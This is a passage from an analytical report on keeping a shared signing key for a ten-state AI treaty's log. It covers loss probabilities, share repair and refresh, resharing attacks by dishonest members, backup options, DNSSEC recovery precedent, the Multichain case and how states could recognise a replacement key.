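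Over ten years, each state has a 26% chance of losing its share. If nobody repairs lost shares, the chance that at least four of the ten states lose theirs is about 25%. If the states repair every loss at the end of each year, the key is lost only if at least four states lose their shares in the same year. The chance of that is about 0.015% a year, or 0.15% over ten years.

| Threshold | Key lost within ten years, no repair | Key lost within ten years, yearly repair |
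|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 9.4% | 0.005% |
| 7 of 10 | 25% | 0.15% |
| 8 of 10 | 51% | 2.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 95% | 95% |

A lost share of a ten-of-ten key can't be repaired, because repair takes as many shares as signing does and only nine remain. If the states with a seven-of-ten key repaired lost shares at every quarterly ceremony, the ten-year risk would fall to about one in 37,000.

The risk from shared equipment could be larger than any of these figures. If four states used the same HSM, and a faulty update had a 1% chance each year of erasing all four shares, the chance of losing the key this way within ten years would be 9.6%.

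### Repairing one share

*A survey and refinement of repairable threshold schemes* (Laing and Stinson, 2018) describes how the other holders can restore a lost share without revealing their own. At least seven must help. If six could rebuild another state's share, they could do so secretly and would then have the seven shares needed to obtain the key.

The lost share is a point on the same polynomial as the helpers' shares, so it equals a weighted sum of them. If state r has lost its share, the weight for helper i is

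ζᵢ = the product of (r − j) / (i − j) over every other helper j

The repair then takes four steps:

1. Each helper multiplies its share by its weight and splits the result into seven random numbers that add up to it.
2. It keeps one of these numbers and sends one to each of the other six helpers.
3. Each helper adds up the seven numbers it now holds and sends the total to state r.
4. State r adds up the seven totals to get its share.

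In the three-party example, the shares were 1, 4 and 7, and two parties could sign. Suppose party 3 loses its 7. The weights of parties 1 and 2 are −1 and 2, so their weighted shares are 10 (−1 modulo 11) and 8. Party 1 splits 10 into 6 and 4, and sends the 4 to party 2. Party 2 splits 8 into 2 and 6, and sends the 2 to party 1. Party 1's total is now 6 + 2 = 8 and party 2's is 4 + 6 = 10. They send these totals to party 3, which adds them to get 18, or 7 modulo 11. If party 1 had sent its weighted share directly to party 3, party 3 could have worked out party 1's share.

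Seven helpers would send 49 messages this way. Laing and Stinson reduce this to 28 by having only one helper in each pair send a number to the other, and prove that no scheme of this kind can use fewer.

Their security proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol, which rival states may not. A dishonest helper could send a wrong number and leave state r with a useless share. State r can detect this by comparing the repaired share with its public key share. Party 3, for example, calculates 2⁷ = 13 modulo 23, which matches the value known from key generation. The comparison doesn't identify the dishonest helper, but state r can try again with another of the 36 possible groups of seven helpers. The open-source library documented in docs.rs' *frost-core 3.0.0* implements this kind of repair and rejects a group of helpers smaller than the threshold. Its final step doesn't compare the result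 with the known public key share, so a treaty's software would have to add that check.

The helpers must also confirm who is asking, because an intruder who requested a repair in state 4's name would receive state 4's share. Requests should therefore come through the state's foreign ministry, and a representative of the state should receive the seven totals in person.

With ten separate keys, a state that loses its key generates a new one, and seven other states certify a key list that includes the new key. The figures in the table still apply, because changing the list takes as many keys as signing does.

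### Refreshing shares against a patient thief

Repair gives a state the same share it had before, so any stolen copy still works. The states therefore also need a way to make old shares useless to outsiders, even when they haven't detected a theft.

*Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed that holders of a long-lived secret should periodically renew their shares without changing the secret. Moti Yung, the trustee who lost his part of the IACR key, co-wrote the paper, so even expertise in secret sharing doesn't prevent such accidents.

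To refresh the shares, each party deals values from a random polynomial whose constant term is zero, and everyone adds the values they receive to their old share. In the three-party example, suppose the parties choose x, 5x and 9x. These add up to 15x, or 4x modulo 11, so the shared polynomial changes from 9 + 3x to 9 + 7x. The shares change from 1, 4 and 7 to 5, 1 and 8, but the private key is still 9.

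A thief who took party 1's share before the refresh and party 2's share after it has two shares that both equal 1. Combining them gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 instead of the key, 9. *Pivot* (2026) explains that one honest contribution is enough to make the new shares unpredictable. The parties again publish commitments, and each first commitment must be g⁰, or 1, because any other value would change the key.

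Refreshing the shares makes the largest difference over decades. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing each state's share. Without refreshes, the chance of collecting at least seven of the ten shares within thirty years is 85%. With a refresh every year, the thief must steal seven in the same year, and the chance of that happening within thirty years is about one in 400,000. Kao shows that refreshing also works for shares of an ML-DSA key. Refreshing doesn't stop a thief who still has access to a state's device, since that thief can take each new share.

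### Resharing and the old shares

The states can also give shares to a new set of members, as they would when a member joins or leaves. At least seven current holders each split their share among the new members, who combine the pieces using the usual weights. The current holders can change the threshold by using polynomials of a different degree. Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* describes repair and resharing for FROST, but advises developers to treat both as experimental until experts have fully reviewed their security.

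Old shares still work after a group replaces one of its members. In an example from Blockchain Commons, Alice, Bob and Eve share a key that needs two signers. Alice and Bob replace Eve with Carol and should then delete their old shares. If Bob secretly keeps his, he and Eve can still sign together, and nobody can tell their signature from one made with the new shares.

If one of the ten states leaves the treaty and keeps its share, it needs six partners who also kept theirs. If three states leave together, they need only four partners. The states that stay must therefore erase their old shares promptly, along with the values they received and any backups.

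Nobody can verify that a departing state has erased its share. The share of an Ed25519 key is only 32 bytes, so an official could have copied it by hand years ago. The state could destroy its HSM in front of inspectors, but that would prove only that one copy is gone. An HSM that never releases its share would give better evidence, if the other states trusted the device and had watched it create the share. Limiting how many old shares can accumulate outside the treaty is the more reliable safeguard. For example, once a second state has left, the remaining members could generate a new ceremony key and certify it with the old one. This rule is inferred from how resharing works and does not come from a published AI treaty proposal.

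### How one member can destroy the key

Erasing old shares too early is also dangerous. Aumasson and Shlomovits (2021), in *Attacking Threshold Wallets*, found a flaw in resharing software that they called "Forget and Forgive". Each member checked the values it received, then overwrote its old share if they were valid, or stopped and kept it if they weren't. One dishonest member could send valid values to some members and invalid values to others, leaving the group with two sets of shares that don't work together. Their earlier talk, *Attacks to deployed threshold signatures* (2020), reported finding attacks on software used by major cryptocurrency exchanges.

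In the ten-state treaty, a dishonest state could send valid values to five of the other nine states and invalid values to four, leaving five with new shares and four with old ones. Neither group could reach seven, even with the attacker's help, and the key would be lost. If the attacker sent valid values to six states instead, those six could sign only with the attacker's new share, which would give the attacker a veto over every certificate.

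The developers fixed the flaw by adding a final round in which nobody saves a new share until every new member has confirmed success. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) found that this fix fails if a member can send different messages to different people. In its example, members A, B, C and D share a key with a threshold of three and are adding E. At the end, E tells A and B that the resharing worked, and tells C and D that it failed. A and B erase their old shares, while C and D keep theirs and discard the new ones. Neither pair can sign without E, so E can blackmail all four.

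Trail of Bits warns of similar damage from the flaw that lets one participant secretly raise the threshold. If this happened during key generation, a trial signature could reveal the problem and the states could start again. After a resharing, they may already have erased the old shares they would need to recover the key.

The members therefore have to agree on whether to erase. *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, by Kondi, Magri and colleagues, gives a way to ensure this agreement for keys that need two signers, even if the other members are offline and catch up later. It also proves, in the standard cryptographic model, that no protocol can do so for larger thresholds if only the minimum number of members needed to sign takes part. So all ten states should attend every refresh or resharing, preferably in one room, where a state can't easily give different answers to different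 members.

They should also keep their old shares until groups of seven have made trial signatures with the new ones, as they do after key generation. That way they still have a working key if something goes wrong, though a thief has a few more hours to steal old shares.

### Comparing backups

A state can reduce its dependence on the others by keeping a backup. The four arrangements below differ mainly in who else could misuse the copy.

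| Backup | What it protects against | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the share at another national site | A fire or a broken device | A second place for thieves to break into |
| An encrypted copy with an outside escrow agent | The loss of all the state's own sites | The agent may refuse to return it, or may obtain the decryption keys |
| Pieces of the share held by the other nine states | The same, without an outside agent | Seven of the others must be willing to help |
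| Encrypted copies of a complete guarded key | The failure of every HSM | One stolen backup and enough recovery shares reveal the whole key |

National copies are the simplest option. If each copy had an independent 3% chance of loss per year, and states replaced lost copies every year, the risk of losing the key within ten years would fall below one in 700 million, even without help from other states. But if a second site doubled the yearly chance of theft in each state from 5% to 10%, the chance that a thief could steal seven shares in one year would rise from one in 12 million to roughly one in 110,000. The protection against loss is probably still worth the added risk of theft.

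An escrow agent that could read ten deposited shares could reconstruct the whole key, so each state should encrypt its copy before depositing it. The state should keep the decryption key in a different building from its own share.

Laing and Stinson describe a scheme in which the holders keep pieces of one another's shares. For ten states, each share is split into pieces, any seven of which can restore it. The states that restore a share gain no new power, since any seven states could already work out the whole key. Each state stores about ten times as much data, which is still only a few hundred bytes, and a repair takes seven messages. But whoever creates the pieces must do so honestly, and the states must replace the pieces after every refresh.

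Old backups are a problem with any shared key. After a refresh, a forgotten backup can't restore the state's current share, but it can still help a thief who has six other shares from the same period. Every refresh therefore has to include all the backups.

### When the DNSSEC root key is lost

If no HSM works, IANA needs five of the seven recovery shares to restore the DNSSEC root key from a backup. While an HSM still works, IANA can copy the keys from it to another one, so losing recovery shares doesn't stop signing. IANA requires one written procedure for the permanent loss of two to four recovery shares and another for the loss of more than four.

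IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers the failure of every HSM. If a site, a backup and the recovery share holders are all available, IANA restores the existing key in another HSM, and nobody outside IANA needs to change anything. If the backup is gone or the holders can't come, IANA generates a new key, signs with it and publishes it as the new starting point for checking DNSSEC signatures.

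A treaty with a guarded key could follow this order, trying another HSM first, then a backup, and creating a new key only if both fail. With a shared key, the states would first try national copies, then have seven holders repair the missing shares. If fewer than seven shares survive, the states need a new key.

### Ten shares in one person's hands

Splitting a key into shares doesn't protect it if one person controls all the shares. Multichain ran a bridge for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, and its nodes jointly controlled the deposits through multi-party computation. In the Singapore High Court case *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the claimant said Multichain's terms had promised that no one person could control the nodes. On July 7, 2023, someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge.

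Blockworks' *Multichain* reports the Multichain team's account of events. The nodes all ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, known as Zhaojun. Chinese police detained him on May 21 and seized his computers, phones and recovery phrases, which left the team without access to the servers. His family later got into the cloud account from his home computer. After the July transfers, his sister moved the remaining deposits elsewhere, and police detained her too. Multichain then shut down.

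Much remains uncertain about this case. Multichain did not defend itself in court, so the judgment mostly repeats the claimant's version, and the judge made no finding about who was responsible. But Multichain had publicly admitted that its chief executive had ultimate control, which meant that arresting the chief executive could lock everyone else out and that a single login was enough to take the money.

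Testing the signatures would not have revealed the problem, because one account can respond on behalf of every node. Inspectors need to see where each state keeps its device, who can log in to it and who pays for the server. They should also ask what would happen if a particular official disappeared.

### A state that falsely claims a loss

A state can prove that it has its share, using the same kind of proof of knowledge as in key generation, but it can't prove that it no longer has it. A government that claims to have lost its share may have hidden it or given it to an ally, or may simply want an excuse not to sign.

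Repairing a lost share removes most of the advantage of falsely claiming the loss. The state gets the same share back, and its claim can excuse a missing signature for only a few days. If it refuses the repair, the other states can treat its missing signature as a refusal to sign. They should never replace a lost share with one that has a new number. If state 10 pretended to lose its share and received share 11, it would have two of the seven shares needed to sign.

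The states should refresh all the shares after every repair, in case a thief has the missing one. Refreshing also means that a hidden old share can't be combined with the new ones. If the states use separate keys instead, they should remove the missing key from the current list for the same reason.

False claims of loss may be hard to tell from honest ones. At a 3% yearly loss rate, an honest state has a 3.5% chance of losing its share at least twice in ten years, and the chance that this happens to at least one of ten honest states is about 30%. A second loss is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. The chance of four honest losses in the same year is only about one in 6,800, so four claims in one year would suggest either a common fault or coordination.

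The treaty could require each state to prove every quarter that it still has its share. Unlike IANA's yearly check, a proof of knowledge shows that the share still works. Regular proofs would reveal accidental losses while seven shares remained. They would also narrow down when a share went missing, which would make it harder for a state to announce a theft years later and disown old signatures.

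### Recognizing a replacement key

If four shares are permanently lost and have no backups, the old key can't certify its successor. No cryptographic proof can then show which new key is the treaty's. IANA's policy requires the method for validating a published root key to prove possession of either that key or the previous one. After a total loss, only possession of the new key can be proved, and anyone can generate a key and prove they possess it. People accept a new root key because they recognize IANA as its publisher. Similarly, IACR could restart its election because its members accepted its board's authority.

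Ten rival states have no such authority unless the treaty creates one. Without a rule, six states could announce one key and four another, and each group could call the other's key a forgery. The treaty could recognize a new key once seven of the ten foreign ministries have sent its hash to a named depositary in signed letters. Two rival keys could then both qualify only if at least four governments endorsed both. No published AI treaty proposal contains such a rule for a log key.

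The letters should also name the last checkpoint that the states accept under the old key, and the new key's first checkpoint should come with a consistency proof from that checkpoint. The old key must be invalid for anything later, even if the missing shares turn up. Otherwise, seven holders of old shares could certify a second set of working keys.

A diplomatic letter can't install a new key on a sealed monitoring device, so inspectors from rival blocs would have to visit each device unless the states had prepared a standby key. The states could generate one soon after the first key, certify it with the first key, and store its shares on different devices at different sites. The monitoring devices would have to be set up in advance to accept the standby key, so it would need the same protection as the key in use. A standby key would make a total loss much less likely, but an accident or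 attack could still destroy both keys.

Before the first ceremony, the states should agree on how they will recognize a new key. After a loss, four states that would rather have no log could block any new key by withholding their letters.
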